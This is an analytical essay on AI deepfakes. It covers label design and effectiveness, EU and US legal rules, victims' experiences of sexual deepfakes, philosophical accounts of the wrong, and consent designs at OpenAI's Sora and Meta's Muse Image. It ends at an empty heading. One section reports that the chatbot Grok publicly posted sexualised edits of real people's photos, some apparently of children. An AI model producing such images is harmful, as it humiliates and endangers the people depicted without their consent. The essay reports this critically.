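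In October 2026, soon after news broke that the actress Mia Goth had filed for divorce, an Instagram account called miagoth_ posted an AI-made image of her in a T-shirt reading "My ex is my biggest fan". Hundreds of thousands of users liked it before anyone identified it as fake, according to *Actress Mia Goth says it’s ‘incomprehensible’ that Instagram allowed an AI image* (gen-ai.news, 2026). Some may just have enjoyed the joke. Goth, who isn't on Instagram, complained to the platform, according to *Mia Goth Calls Out Instagram for Allowing AI Images of Her* (Bryant, 2026).

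The account had more than a million followers and a blue verification tick, according to gen-ai.news' *Nobody is safe from celebrity AI deepfakes* (2026), which summarises The Verge's reporting. Users can now get the tick by paying for a subscription, without much of an identity check. People who still think it confirms identity may therefore assume the post is authentic. If Instagram added an AI label, the label would have to counter an impression created by Instagram's own tick.

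Instagram's rules at the time may not have required a label. When Rijsbosch and colleagues checked in August, creators had to label realistic AI-made video and audio, but not still images. Meta extended the rule to realistic AI-made images on 2 December and will limit the reach of unlabelled ones it detects, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*. Accounts that repeatedly break the rule will also lose recommendations. But an impersonator is unlikely to add a label, so in cases like Goth's the new rule depends on Meta detecting the fake.

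### What makes a label noticeable

Some labels are easy to miss even when the platform has applied them. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible. The rest were in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open. Marks inside the picture can also be easy to overlook. Of 31 posts with such a mark, 14 had only a small Gemini symbol in the bottom corner, which means little to someone who doesn't know Gemini is Google's AI.

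People seem to look at labels placed in front of them. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements and brain activity of 30 people viewing real and AI-made faces, with and without labels. Participants glanced at labelled faces more often, but each glance was shorter. The labels also changed an early brain response that researchers associate with noticing a mismatch. But participants viewed the faces one at a time in a laboratory, not while scrolling through a feed.

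*Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) compared ten label designs in an experiment with 911 people, some of whom saw no label. The designs differed in tone, colour and icon, position, and amount of detail. Labels made participants more likely to believe that a post was AI-made, but their trust in the label depended on its design. No design significantly changed whether participants said they would like, comment on or share the post.

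A label's wording affects what people take it to mean. Gamage and colleagues cite earlier research in which people reliably connected "AI-generated" with content made by AI, but the phrase did poorly at signalling that something was misleading. "Manipulated" and "Not real" did better.

More detail doesn't seem to discourage sharing either. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 participants found detailed labels more transparent than basic ones but were no less willing to engage with the images. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an audit by the research group AI Forensics, found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI content on TikTok. Other studies cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues have found that labels can reduce engagement, so the question remains open. If labels don't reduce sharing, a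 labelled video of the mayor will reach about as many people as an unlabelled one, and some viewers will see a copy that has lost its label.

### Unlabelled fakes gain credibility

Labels also affect how people judge posts without them. If some posts in a feed carry warnings, viewers may assume that someone has checked the others. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect and first found it with warnings on false news. Mitrevska and colleagues note that it persisted even after researchers explained to participants how the labelling worked.

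Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested for a similar effect with AI labels. They asked 1,354 people to judge news posts that paired a true or false claim with an AI-made or human-made image. Labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI-made images, as intended. But they also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, which carried no label. Participants seem to have treated the missing label as a sign that the claim was true, though it meant only that the image was not AI-made.

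The effect may not occur with every kind of label. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) cites a study in which labels resembling nutrition information rated the authenticity of news, and unlabelled misinformation gained no credibility. Such labels describe a particular article, whereas a simple AI label sorts posts into two groups, which may make its absence seem more meaningful.

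A deepfake that has lost its label looks to the viewer like any other unlabelled post, so it could benefit from the same mistake. Whether partial labelling reduces deception overall then depends on how many fakes get labels. Suppose a share *c* of the deepfakes in a feed carry labels. Each label lowers belief in the deepfake it is attached to by an amount *d*, and the presence of labels elsewhere raises belief in each unlabelled deepfake by *e*. If all the deepfakes have equally large audiences, average belief in them falls only if

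*c* × *d* > (1 − *c*) × *e*.

If 14 of 43 deepfakes are labelled, *d* must be at least twice as large as *e* for labelling to help. At the 61% rate from the upload test, *d* would need to be only about two-thirds of *e*. Nobody has measured both quantities on a real platform. The calculation also leaves out false posts with human-made images, which never get a label and seem more credible when other posts are labelled.

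### Authentic recordings become easier to dismiss

The liar's dividend depends on the opposite error, doubting an authentic recording. A false label can create that doubt. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, viewers of the genuine confession rated John Carter less guilty when a warning wrongly called it a deepfake.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe two other experiments in which warnings made people more suspicious of real videos as well as deepfakes, because they couldn't tell them apart. They also cite evidence that maliciously labelling authentic content as misinformation can damage its credibility. In their own survey, participants were more hesitant to believe true claims if the accompanying image carried an AI label. A charity that illustrates an accurate report with an honestly labelled AI image may therefore lose some of its readers' trust.

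These experiments measure suspicion, but the liar's dividend also requires the person on the recording to deny it and be believed. The implied truth effect might make an unlabelled authentic recording more credible, and so harder to deny. Much depends on how complete people think the labelling is. Viewers who expect platforms to catch every fake will trust an unlabelled video, which could be fake, while viewers who know that platforms miss many fakes have a reason to believe someone who falsely denies a real recording.

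Platforms can reduce the damage from false labels by letting people challenge them. YouTube lets creators remove a label that its detection system has added, but not one based on more reliable signals such as metadata. TikTok doesn't let users remove its automatic labels. C2PA can help authenticate genuine recordings, because cameras and editing programs can use it to sign a file to show where it came from. But a platform that strips the metadata from AI-made videos will strip it from signed authentic ones too.

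### What the EU requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides responsibility for labelling between the companies that supply AI systems ("providers") and those who use them professionally ("deployers"). Social media platforms fall under a separate law, the Digital Services Act.

| Who | Duty | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, such as the company behind a video generator | Put machine-readable marks on the system's output | Viewers may not be able to see the marks |
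| Deployer, such as an advertising agency that makes a deepfake | Visibly disclose that the deepfake is AI-made | Lighter disclosure for evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works |
| Private person acting for non-professional purposes | None under the AI Act | The provider must still mark the file |
| Platform with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess and reduce systemic risks; prominent labels are one option | No direct duty to label every deepfake |

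The duties for providers and deployers took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Makers of artistic and satirical works must also disclose, but a lighter rule lets them do so in a way that doesn't interfere with people's enjoyment of the work.

The EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, includes a standard set of icons for AI content. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that platforms adopt the icons too, so that users no longer have to learn a different label on each app.

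The exemption for private people leaves a large gap, because many people who post deepfakes don't do it for work. The AI Act doesn't require someone who makes the bribery video at home to annoy the mayor to label it. The provider has to embed a machine-readable mark, but viewers will see a label only if the mark survives and the platform chooses to act on it. Other laws, such as those on defamation, may still apply.

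### Do the rules mainly burden honest users?

Critics of compulsory labels argue that the rule will burden honest people, who will comply, while people who want to deceive will ignore it. *Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes accounts on X that alter real photographs of celebrities to invent pregnancies, affairs and drastic weight changes. Many of the accounts are verified, so they can earn money from X if a post goes viral, and a label would undermine the false stories they post.

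Wu and colleagues analyse this incentive in a mathematical model of a platform that requires creators to disclose their use of AI. A creator who discloses takes a certain loss, *f*, because viewers value labelled content less. One who conceals it loses viewers' trust, *k*, and pays a penalty, *p*, but only if the platform detects the concealment, which happens with probability *β*. In a simplified version of the model, concealment pays if

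*f* > *β* × (*k* + *p*).

If the platform catches one concealed fake in three, the penalty and the loss of trust must together be more than three times the cost of disclosure to deter anyone. In the full model, compulsory disclosure benefits the platform only when AI content is neither very poor nor very good and the savings from using AI are moderate. Even then, it reduces creators' total earnings. But the model treats disclosure as a business decision about content in general, and doesn't include the harm a deepfake does to the person in it.

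Labels won't stop determined deceivers, as critics point out, but they may be only a small burden on honest users. Gamage and colleagues found no significant loss of engagement, and a mark that the provider adds automatically takes the user no effort. Labels also help honest users when other people repost their work. A comedian's clip of the mayor might be an obvious joke on the comedian's own page but look like real footage on someone else's, so a mark that stays with the file protects both the mayor and the comedian.

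Creators applied roughly 40% of the labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on Instagram and TikTok, so relying on honest users does get some content labelled. Penalties such as Meta's could persuade some other users to add labels, because the threat of losing recommendations raises *p* for people who depend on a large audience. The penalties will have less effect on someone who makes a fake with an open-weight model that adds no marks and posts it from a disposable account, since the platform is less likely to detect the fake and the user loses little if the account is penalized.

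## Is the person shown harmed if nobody is deceived?

Suppose everyone who sees a picture reads its label and believes it. The person in the picture may still have a complaint. Sexual deepfakes are the clearest test because many of them never fooled anyone. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses. *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (Rini and Cohen, 2022) describes how members of the forum requested custom videos of particular women, so the people who ordered these videos knew they were fake.

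Sexual deepfakes have also been the most common kind. *There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 96% to 98% of deepfake videos online are pornographic and that about 99% of the people they depict are women. The estimates come from reports published in 2019 and 2023, before popular apps let anyone make video from a written request, so the pornographic share may well be lower now.

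### What victims describe

In June 2024, Flynn and colleagues interviewed 15 Australian adults who were victims of sexual deepfakes, 11 of them women. They also interviewed ten people who had made or shared such images, or threatened to.

The victims, to whom the researchers gave pseudonyms, described anxiety, depression and shame. Stella drank heavily. Poppy felt violated, exposed and betrayed. Kim left social media and group chats, and found it stressful to be in a room with other people. She also received threats, including one to kill her mother.

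Some of the harm depended on other people believing the images were real. Taylor found fake sexual images of herself on a subscription page in her name. When she told one of her managers the page was fake, he said he had thought it was her side hustle. Ashanti worried about what an employer's background check might find. Several victims dreaded having to prove that the images weren't real, which Flynn and colleagues identify as a harm specific to deepfakes. Stella did not want to explain herself to a male police officer. The man who sent her the images insisted that they showed her and that nobody would know otherwise.

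A label that nobody could remove might have helped all three women. A hidden watermark might have helped too, by giving them some evidence to show an employer or the police.

Other harms would remain even if everyone knew the images were fake. In their small town, Kim's mother started getting messages about the images, and Kim was embarrassed that her mother had seen them. Zara was anxious because someone could share hers at any time. Ashanti could never be sure that every copy was gone. Kim said that "the unknown stuff kills you as much as the image that goes out". Even when an image is labelled as fake, the victim does not know who has the file or what they will do with it.

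These interviews are good evidence of the kinds of harm that occur, but they can't show how common each kind is. The sample was small, and because participants volunteered, people with the worst experiences may have stayed away. The researchers spoke to each person only once, so they can't say how long the effects last.

The consequences can be much worse where a woman's sexual reputation affects her whole family. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) describes Riya, a 23-year-old student who was active in several voluntary organisations. After other students circulated sexual images with her face, people pressured her to resign from all the organisations, and her mother told her to quit her studies. She didn't go to the police because she feared a complaint would attract the media and provoke retaliation. People may have believed the images were real, but the scandal alone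 could have produced the same pressure.

### Real photographs as a comparison

A leaked intimate photograph shows something that happened, so it usually deceives nobody, but it can still do great damage. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), a survey in several countries, covers image-based sexual abuse in general, including the sharing of real photographs without consent. Of the victims, 61.4% reported at least one harm, and 33.4% reported harm to their mental health, which women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report.

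False belief therefore can't be the only thing that makes sexual images harmful. Leaked photographs are an imperfect comparison because, unlike deepfakes, they reveal something private. But Flynn and colleagues found that deepfake victims described much the same distress, withdrawal and loss of control that earlier researchers had found in victims of leaked photographs.

Some victims in the survey also said they had suffered no harm because nobody had distributed the images. One young woman in Mexico explained that nothing had appeared online or reached her relatives. This is some evidence against the view of McGlynn and Toparlak (2024), who argue in a briefing on criminal law that creating a sexual deepfake is itself a harm. They say that many victims experience the creation as an assault and an implicit threat, and that it makes no difference to them that the image is AI-made. Both descriptions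 can be accurate, because people react differently to the same act. A company can't know in advance how a particular person will react.

None of these researchers compared victims of labelled images with victims of unlabelled ones, so their work can't show how much distress a label prevents, if any. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that identifying content as AI-generated "does not necessarily prevent the harm from occurring". That is a reasonable inference from what victims say, but it isn't a measurement. A label would probably help victims prove that an image is fake but do little about the humiliation or the loss of control. To test this, researchers could interview people whose images circulated openly as fakes and compare them with people whose images someone passed off as real.

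Nobody knows how many people this affects either. Flynn and colleagues cite studies in which between 1.8% and 14.1% of adults said they were victims. In a survey by Thorn, a child-safety organisation, 6% of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 said they were. But in Steel (2026), *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, 36.3% of 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 reported that someone had made a sexualized AI image of them without their consent. The two surveys covered different ages and used different methods, but a sixfold gap is still too large for anyone to rely on either figure alone. *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, a review of the research, says that there is little work on prevalence and that many studies count deepfakes together with other sexual images.

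### How other people judge a labelled deepfake

The public judges sexual deepfakes very differently from non-sexual ones. *Deepfake Privacy* (Kugler and Pace, 2021) surveyed a representative sample of American adults. Respondents thought pornographic deepfakes made without consent were extremely harmful, and most wanted criminal penalties for their creators. Labeling the video as fictional did not make it seem any less wrong to them.

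A label did make non-sexual deepfakes seem substantially less wrong. Respondents also judged these videos more harshly if they showed something inherently defamatory, such as illegal drug use. The pattern makes sense if people object to non-sexual deepfakes mainly because they are a kind of lie, which a label corrects. They must object to something else in sexual deepfakes.

In a follow-up study, people judged that making and sharing deepfake pornography was as harmful as sharing real intimate images without consent, and slightly more blameworthy. Kugler and Pace conclude that American courts should allow bans on both kinds of image on the same terms. They think defamation law is probably the only law that can be used against non-sexual deepfakes.

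These results describe the opinions of onlookers, who may be wrong about what helps the person depicted. Onlookers may well overestimate how much labels help when a deepfake is non-sexual, since even a detailed fact-check didn't repair Nancy Pelosi's reputation.

Onlookers' judgements of harm also depend on who is in the image. Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025) showed AI-made nude images to 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and varied the race and gender of the supposed victim. According to Flynn and colleagues, participants thought male victims suffered less than female ones, and Black women less than Asian or white women. A company that used public opinion to decide which depictions are harmful would adopt these biases.

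People who make sexual deepfakes often think they are harmless. One man told Flynn and colleagues it was "just a bit of banter", and another had assumed the images would never get back to the woman. Le and Döring (2026), in *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, found similar attitudes in Reddit discussions started by victims, perpetrators and bystanders. Many replies offered support or moral reflection, but others played down the harm or showed fascination with the technology. A disclaimer could make this worse by giving the maker an excuse, though neither team tested that.

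### Grok's public replies

Grok, the AI system made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began using it to sexualise photographs of real people, and Grok posted many of the results publicly in reply. Flynn and colleagues cite research that found widespread use of Grok to make sexual deepfakes of female celebrities, private individuals and minors.

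The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not count altered photographs of real people separately from other sexualised images, so its estimate does not show how many people Grok depicted without their consent.

On 9 January 2026, X restricted Grok's image replies to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then make the images, and users were easier to trace, but X still did not obtain consent from the people shown. Critics objected that X was now charging for the feature. Less than a week later, X announced that it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

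By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and the European Commission each opened an investigation that month. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a paper on the technologies used to make such images, cites an NBC News report from April that Apple had also threatened to remove Grok from its App Store.

Many viewers could tell that AI had made the image because it came from an AI system's account. It often appeared directly below the original photograph, so they could also see what Grok had changed. A visible label would have added almost nothing. But the woman in the photograph still found a sexual image of herself under her own post, where her friends and colleagues could see it, and any other user could have Grok make another.

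The humiliation may even have been worse because the image was openly fake. A fake that someone passes off as real works only if viewers believe it, but a public reply from Grok showed everyone that a stranger could make such an image of the woman whenever they liked.

The Grok images are the best real example of sexual deepfakes with an almost perfect disclaimer, and the disclaimer did not make them acceptable to the people depicted or to regulators. Nobody knows how the same women would have felt if the images had looked like leaked photographs. They might have felt worse, because they would also have had to convince people that the images were fake.

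### A label clause in American law

On 13 January 2026, the U.S. Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act of 2025, which would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves, or "intimate digital forgeries" in the bill's terms. One of the bill's findings is that labels do not reduce the harm to the people depicted. This is a political judgement, since the studies of victims above did not test it.

A separate clause of the bill gives that judgement legal force. An image counts as a forgery if a reasonable person viewing it "as a whole" could not distinguish it from an authentic one. This applies regardless of what a label, accompanying information or the setting implies about its authenticity, so writing "AI-generated" across a realistic picture would not be a defence. The definition excludes obvious cartoons, because the picture itself must be realistic.

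The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, similarly tests whether a reasonable person could tell the image from a real one, but it has no clause about labels. Someone who posts a labelled sexual deepfake could therefore argue that the label lets viewers tell it is fake, an argument the DEFIANCE Act would rule out. A court might reject that argument by considering only the picture, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act is less clear on this point than the DEFIANCE Act.

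| | TAKE IT DOWN Act | DEFIANCE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status on 5 December 2026 | In force | Passed by the Senate; no vote in the House |
| Who acts against the offender | Prosecutors | The person depicted, through a lawsuit |
| What it covers | Publishing an intimate image, or threatening to | Making a forgery, sharing it, soliciting and receiving it, or possessing it with intent to share |
| Duty on platforms | Remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request | None |
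| Effect of a label | Not specified | The image still counts as a forgery |

The difference in what the two measures cover matters more for AI systems than the label clause does, because a system can make an image for one user without anyone publishing it. Under the DEFIANCE Act, that user could already be liable for producing it. The rules are stricter for users who intend to share the image. Without that intent, the person depicted must show that the user knew, or recklessly ignored, both that they had not consented and that making the image had harmed them or was likely to.

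It is less clear whether the company that runs the system could also be liable. The bill applies to anyone who "knowingly produced" a forgery, and a company could argue that it knew nothing about a particular image, though that argument would be less convincing after thousands of complaints.

A successful claimant could recover $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment, or could instead recover actual damages, including the defendant's profits. Claimants would have ten years to sue and could ask the court to let them use a pseudonym. A pseudonym could help victims like Riya, who feared the publicity of a complaint.

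The House has not voted on the bill, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026). Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on 17 November to ask for a vote, CBS News reported in *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). The campaign group Fight for the Future warns in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters will have to start again if the House doesn't vote before its December break.

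### What separates a deepfake from a fantasy?

Everyone in the studies above knew about the images. A harder case is a sexual deepfake that its maker keeps on a secure computer and never shows to anyone, and that the person in it never finds out about. It deceives nobody and causes that person no distress. Many people think making it is still wrong, but they also think private sexual fantasies are normally acceptable, even though the people in them haven't consented. If neither the deepfake nor the fantasy affects anyone else, it is hard to explain why only the deepfake is wrong. Philosophers call this the "pervert's dilemma".

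The secret file in the dilemma deceives nobody, so a disclaimer would have nothing to correct. If making the file is wrong, the reason must be something other than deception, and a disclaimer can't make it right.

Carl Öhman, whose work Benn (2025) discusses in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, argues that one secret deepfake, taken alone, is no worse than a fantasy, but that we should look at the practice as a whole. Most deepfake pornography is made by men and depicts women, and in his view it contributes to the degradation of women in society in a way that private fantasy itself does not. On this view, realistic erotic drawings of real people would be wrong only in a society where making them was part of a similar practice.

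This explains why nudification apps are a social problem, but it gives an odd account of what the maker did to the woman in the picture. As Benn points out, arguments about the effects on women as a group don't explain why she has a complaint of her own. They also don't easily account for the four men among the victims in Flynn and colleagues' study, who seem to have much the same complaint as the women.

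Rini and Cohen focus on the individual, describing sexual deepfakes as "virtual domination", in which the maker turns someone else into a digital toy that does whatever the maker wants. A disclaimer is irrelevant because the maker's pleasure comes partly from controlling the image of a specific woman, who everyone knows did not take part. This fits the Grok episode well, since users sexualised women in front of an audience that often included the women themselves.

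It fits the secret file less well. People also control what happens in their fantasies, so control over an imaginary version of someone can't be enough to make an act wrong. Rini and Cohen could answer that the file exists outside the maker's head, where others could find it. Almost every real file carries that risk, which is a good practical reason not to make one. But the dilemma assumes that nobody will ever find the file, so this answer doesn't solve it.

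### Forcing someone to respond

Rini and Cohen also describe a harm that applies to non-sexual deepfakes. They start from a political legend about Lyndon Johnson, which they think is almost certainly untrue. Johnson supposedly told an aide to spread a rumour that an opponent had sex with pigs. When the aide objected that nobody would believe it, Johnson replied that he just wanted to make the man deny it.

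Now imagine a deepfake of the same scene. Most people realise it is fake, but comedians joke and journalists ask about it until the politician has to hold a press conference to deny it. Rini and Cohen call this "illocutionary harm", meaning that somebody has illegitimately forced a person to say something they did not want to say. They compare it to the confessions that totalitarian governments extract from citizens, though a press conference is much less serious. They argue that the politician suffers this harm even if everyone accepts the denial.

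This account doesn't apply to private fantasies or secret files, because nobody has to respond to them. Novels, cartoons and written rumours are harder to separate from deepfakes, because any of them can also force a politician to issue a denial, as the legend shows. The only difference may be that a realistic video attracts more attention.

A label probably reduces this harm, because it leaves the politician with less to deny. But it can't help when the claim in the fake recording is true. Suppose a labelled deepfake shows the mayor announcing that they have cancer, and the mayor really does have cancer but has told only their family. The label is accurate, since the mayor never made the announcement, but reporters will still ask about the mayor's health. The mayor must then lie, reveal the illness or refuse to answer, which people may take as confirmation. Rini and Cohen make a similar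 point about public figures who are forced to discuss their sexuality.

### Control over one's own image

Other philosophers think people have a right to some control over realistic depictions of themselves. De Ruiter (2021) argues that deepfakes are morally suspect but not always wrong. Whether one is wrong depends on whether the person would object to the portrayal, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. A label can prevent the deception but doesn't address the person's objection, which de Ruiter considers the most distinctive part of the wrong because our faces and voices are so closely linked to our identities.

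De Ruiter's view separates deepfakes from fantasies more easily, because a fantasy doesn't use digital data from anyone's face or voice. Drawings and fiction are harder to separate from deepfakes. Politicians often object to unflattering cartoons, but few people think politicians should be able to veto them. If a label removes the deception, de Ruiter needs another reason to treat a realistic video differently from a cartoon.

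A realistic image may harm the person shown even if nobody is deceived, because such images are unusually hard to set aside. According to one argument that starts from this point, each of us has an interest in shaping how other people relate to us, and so a right that others not deliberately tamper with our social identity. On this view, someone who distributes a realistic but false image of a person interferes with that identity, even if viewers know the image is false. A written story interferes less, because it's easier to keep separate from what we think of the real person.

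The Pelosi experiment gives this argument some support, but it didn't include a cartoon or a written story with the same content. Studies that have compared deepfakes with text have had conflicting results.

This argument also leads to a different conclusion about the secret file. Someone who makes a deepfake only for private use isn't trying to change how others see the person shown, so making it may not be wrong in itself. It is still risky, because the file could leak and the maker may start to treat that person differently.

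### Wronged without being harmed

Benn disagrees and thinks the secret file wrongs the person in it. The argument begins with real photographs. If a hidden camera in a holiday rental records two people having consensual sex, they have consented to the sex but not to the recording. Making a sexual image of someone therefore needs its own consent, separate from consent to the act.

Benn then argues that a deepfake can be an image "of" someone in the same way, because people can recognise the person in it and it comes from a photograph of them. Editing doesn't break that connection, since Victorian studios routinely retouched portraits and we still consider the results pictures of the sitters. Adding sexual content to an ordinary photograph turns it into pornography of that person, so the maker needs their consent. Without it, the maker wrongs them as soon as the image exists, whether or not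 anyone else sees it or suffers.

Benn finds two more familiar explanations, defamation and privacy, insufficient. Defamation requires a damaging lie, but making an image of a child as a victim of abuse is clearly wrong even though it doesn't portray the child as immoral. A violation of privacy requires an intrusion into someone's actual private life, and a deepfake made from a public photograph reveals nothing about that life.

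Fantasies pass Benn's test because they don't produce an image. But Benn allows that a purely synthetic sexual picture can be objectionable if its maker intends people to recognise someone in it, and the same reasoning seems to apply to a detailed pencil drawing. It seems more plausible that making a realistic sexual drawing of a colleague is also wrong than that the argument condemns too much, as critics may say. The wrong usually seems less serious, though, because a drawing is harder to make and to mistake for a photograph.

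Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, also thinks that accounts based on harm are incomplete. Kirkpatrick argues that people have a legitimate interest in deciding how others may use their image, and that an AI system that simulates someone can take that authority from them. Kirkpatrick accepts some other uses of a person's image but objects to algorithmic simulation. A sceptic will ask why software takes away a person's authority when a skilled portrait painter doesn't. Part of the answer is that software can produce thousands of convincing scenes in an afternoon and a painter can't, but that doesn't explain why a single picture would be wrong.

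An interactive copy might raise further objections. *"Hollow Pursuits" and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, an October 2026 article, distinguishes control over how a person is represented from control over the relationships others can have with the representation. A voice clone that answers questions as the mayor could be completely accurate and clearly labelled and still let strangers hold intimate conversations with a version of the mayor that the mayor never agreed to.

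### A harmless picture with a label

These arguments all imply that sharing a sexual deepfake without consent is wrong even if it is labelled, but they lead to different conclusions about ordinary pictures. The table applies each argument to two labelled depictions of the mayor, both made without permission and shared online.

| Source of the wrong | Mayor taking a bribe | Mayor opening a library |
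|---|---|---|
| Degradation of a group | Not wrong for this reason | Not wrong |
| Forced response | Wrong if the mayor has to answer it | Not wrong |
| Unwilling portrayal | Wrong, because almost any mayor would object | Depends on whether this mayor would object |
| Tampering with social identity | Wrong, though a label may lessen the effect | Not wrong, because it changes nothing important |
| Lack of consent | Probably wrong, if fake political conduct needs consent | Unclear |
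| Loss of authority over one's image | Wrong | Probably wrong |

The mayor therefore has a complaint about the bribery video under most of the arguments, even if nobody believes the video. The complaint is weaker than that of someone shown in a sexual deepfake, and there may be good reasons to override it when the person holds public office.

The library picture tests how far a right to control one's image should extend. If the mayor has a right to refuse every realistic AI picture, a company needs permission even for one that flatters the mayor and deceives nobody. A right that broad seems too strong. Newspapers publish unflattering real photographs without permission every day, and a labelled picture of a mayor at a library does the mayor little harm that such photographs don't.

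Benn's approach avoids this result by requiring consent only for certain uses, but Benn doesn't give a complete list. It includes pornography, and advertising and fake political statements probably belong on it too. A picture of a private person in a swimsuit, a voice clone reading a bedtime story and a video of a colleague dancing badly are harder to classify. The people depicted might also disagree about them, since one colleague might share the dancing video with friends while another might be embarrassed enough to avoid the office.

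## Can consent decide which depictions are allowed?

A company that requires the colleague's permission for the dancing video leaves the decision to the person with the most at stake. The company doesn't have to guess how the colleague would feel or rank scenes by how embarrassing they are, but it still has to decide what counts as permission. OpenAI treated people as unwilling until they agreed, while Meta briefly treated adults with public Instagram accounts as willing until they objected.

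### Recording yourself for Sora

OpenAI launched the Sora app on 30 September 2025 and closed it on 26 April 2026. People willing to appear in other users' videos recorded their own face and voice to create a "character" (originally a "cameo"). According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), they chose who could use their character and could revoke access at any time. They could also see, delete or report any video that used it, including other users' unpublished drafts. An optional stricter setting limited embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance.

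When a user uploaded photographs of family or friends, OpenAI had only the user's word that those people had consented, so it set tighter limits on what the videos could show and always added a watermark when users shared them.

The table compares both routes with Meta's feature.

| | Sora character | Photograph uploaded to Sora | Instagram account tagged in Muse Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives permission | The person shown | The uploader, on that person's behalf | Nobody; the account holder has to opt out |
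| How the person finds out | They can see every video and draft | The uploader tells them, or they come across it | They come across it |
| Other limits | Extra safeguards, with a stricter option | Stricter safeguards than for characters | Filters for violent, sexual and defamatory images |

### How Bryan Cranston appeared anyway

Soon after Sora launched, users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his permission. OpenAI already had an opt-in policy for living people, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns*, so the problem was enforcement.

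The character system controlled access to recordings that people had made of themselves. Cranston hadn't authorised one, but users still generated videos of him, presumably because the model had learned his appearance in training. To enforce its policy, OpenAI also needed filters to detect him in requests and finished videos, and some videos got past them. A company with a consent rule therefore has to block famous faces however users ask for them, and check uploaded photographs to protect everyone else.

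In October 2025, OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, two talent agencies and a trade association for agents. The company had strengthened its safeguards against copying a voice or likeness without express consent, and it agreed to respond quickly to complaints. The opt-in policy did not change. Faster responses help people who know that a video exists and can get the company's attention. Cranston had help from a union and talent agencies, which most people don't have.

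### Three days of Muse Image

Meta launched its image generator, Muse Image, on 7 July 2026. Anyone could put an adult into an AI-made picture by tagging that person's public Instagram account. The account's owner received no notice and had to opt out to prevent this, according to the Axios article *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*.

SAG-AFTRA advised its members and all other Instagram users to opt out. The consumer group Public Citizen called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy. Meta withdrew it on 10 July.

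Meta said the tool had protections against violent, sexual and defamatory images of real people, so the feature combined a content rule with an opt-out. A defender of this design could add that the account holders had already made their photographs public, and that most pictures people make of their friends are harmless. Many people never change a default setting, so an opt-in version might have been able to depict very few people.

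Creative Artists Agency (CAA), a talent agency that also signed the Sora statement, wanted Meta to obtain "clear, documented consent". It argued that artists should be able to set their own terms, monitor how others use their likeness and prevent fake endorsements. An opt-out gives no such control to people who have never heard of the feature. Someone who posts a holiday photograph has agreed to let strangers look at it, but not to appear in whatever scenes those strangers invent.

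Whether opt-in or opt-out is the better default depends partly on which mistakes are worse. Suppose 1,000 people have public accounts, 300 of them would object to appearing in AI images, and one person in ten changes the default when it doesn't suit them. An opt-out leaves 270 people available against their wishes. An opt-in leaves out 630 willing people. The opt-in results in more mistakes, so the opt-out is worse only if exposing an objector is more than 630 ÷ 270, or about 2.3, times as bad as leaving out a willing person.

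These numbers are invented, but the opt-in's mistakes seem much less serious. A friend who wants to make a picture can ask the other person to change the setting, while the 270 objectors can't easily fix their problem because they don't know about it. Meta could have reduced this problem by notifying people whenever someone used their likeness, so that they could opt out after the first picture.

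An opt-out tied to an account also fails when the account doesn't belong to the person in the photographs. If someone had tagged the fake Mia Goth account, only the impostor could have opted out.

### Who is giving consent?

A user's statement that the person depicted agreed is weak evidence of consent. Someone who wants to humiliate a former partner will tick a box that says the partner agreed. The box may still remind honest users to ask first, and it gives the company a clear reason to ban someone who lied.

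A recording is better evidence of consent because the person shown normally has to take part, though someone could try to pass the check with a deepfake of the mayor. A company could require a recording from everyone in every uploaded photograph, but it would collect the faces and voices of many people who never wanted to use its product.

The privacy problem is even harder when a private individual wants to opt out. The system can refuse every request to depict them only if it recognises them, so the company must store something that identifies their face. People who want the least to do with the company would have to give it some of their most sensitive data. An opt-in avoids this because the system can refuse to depict anyone who hasn't given permission.

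### Consent to which scene?

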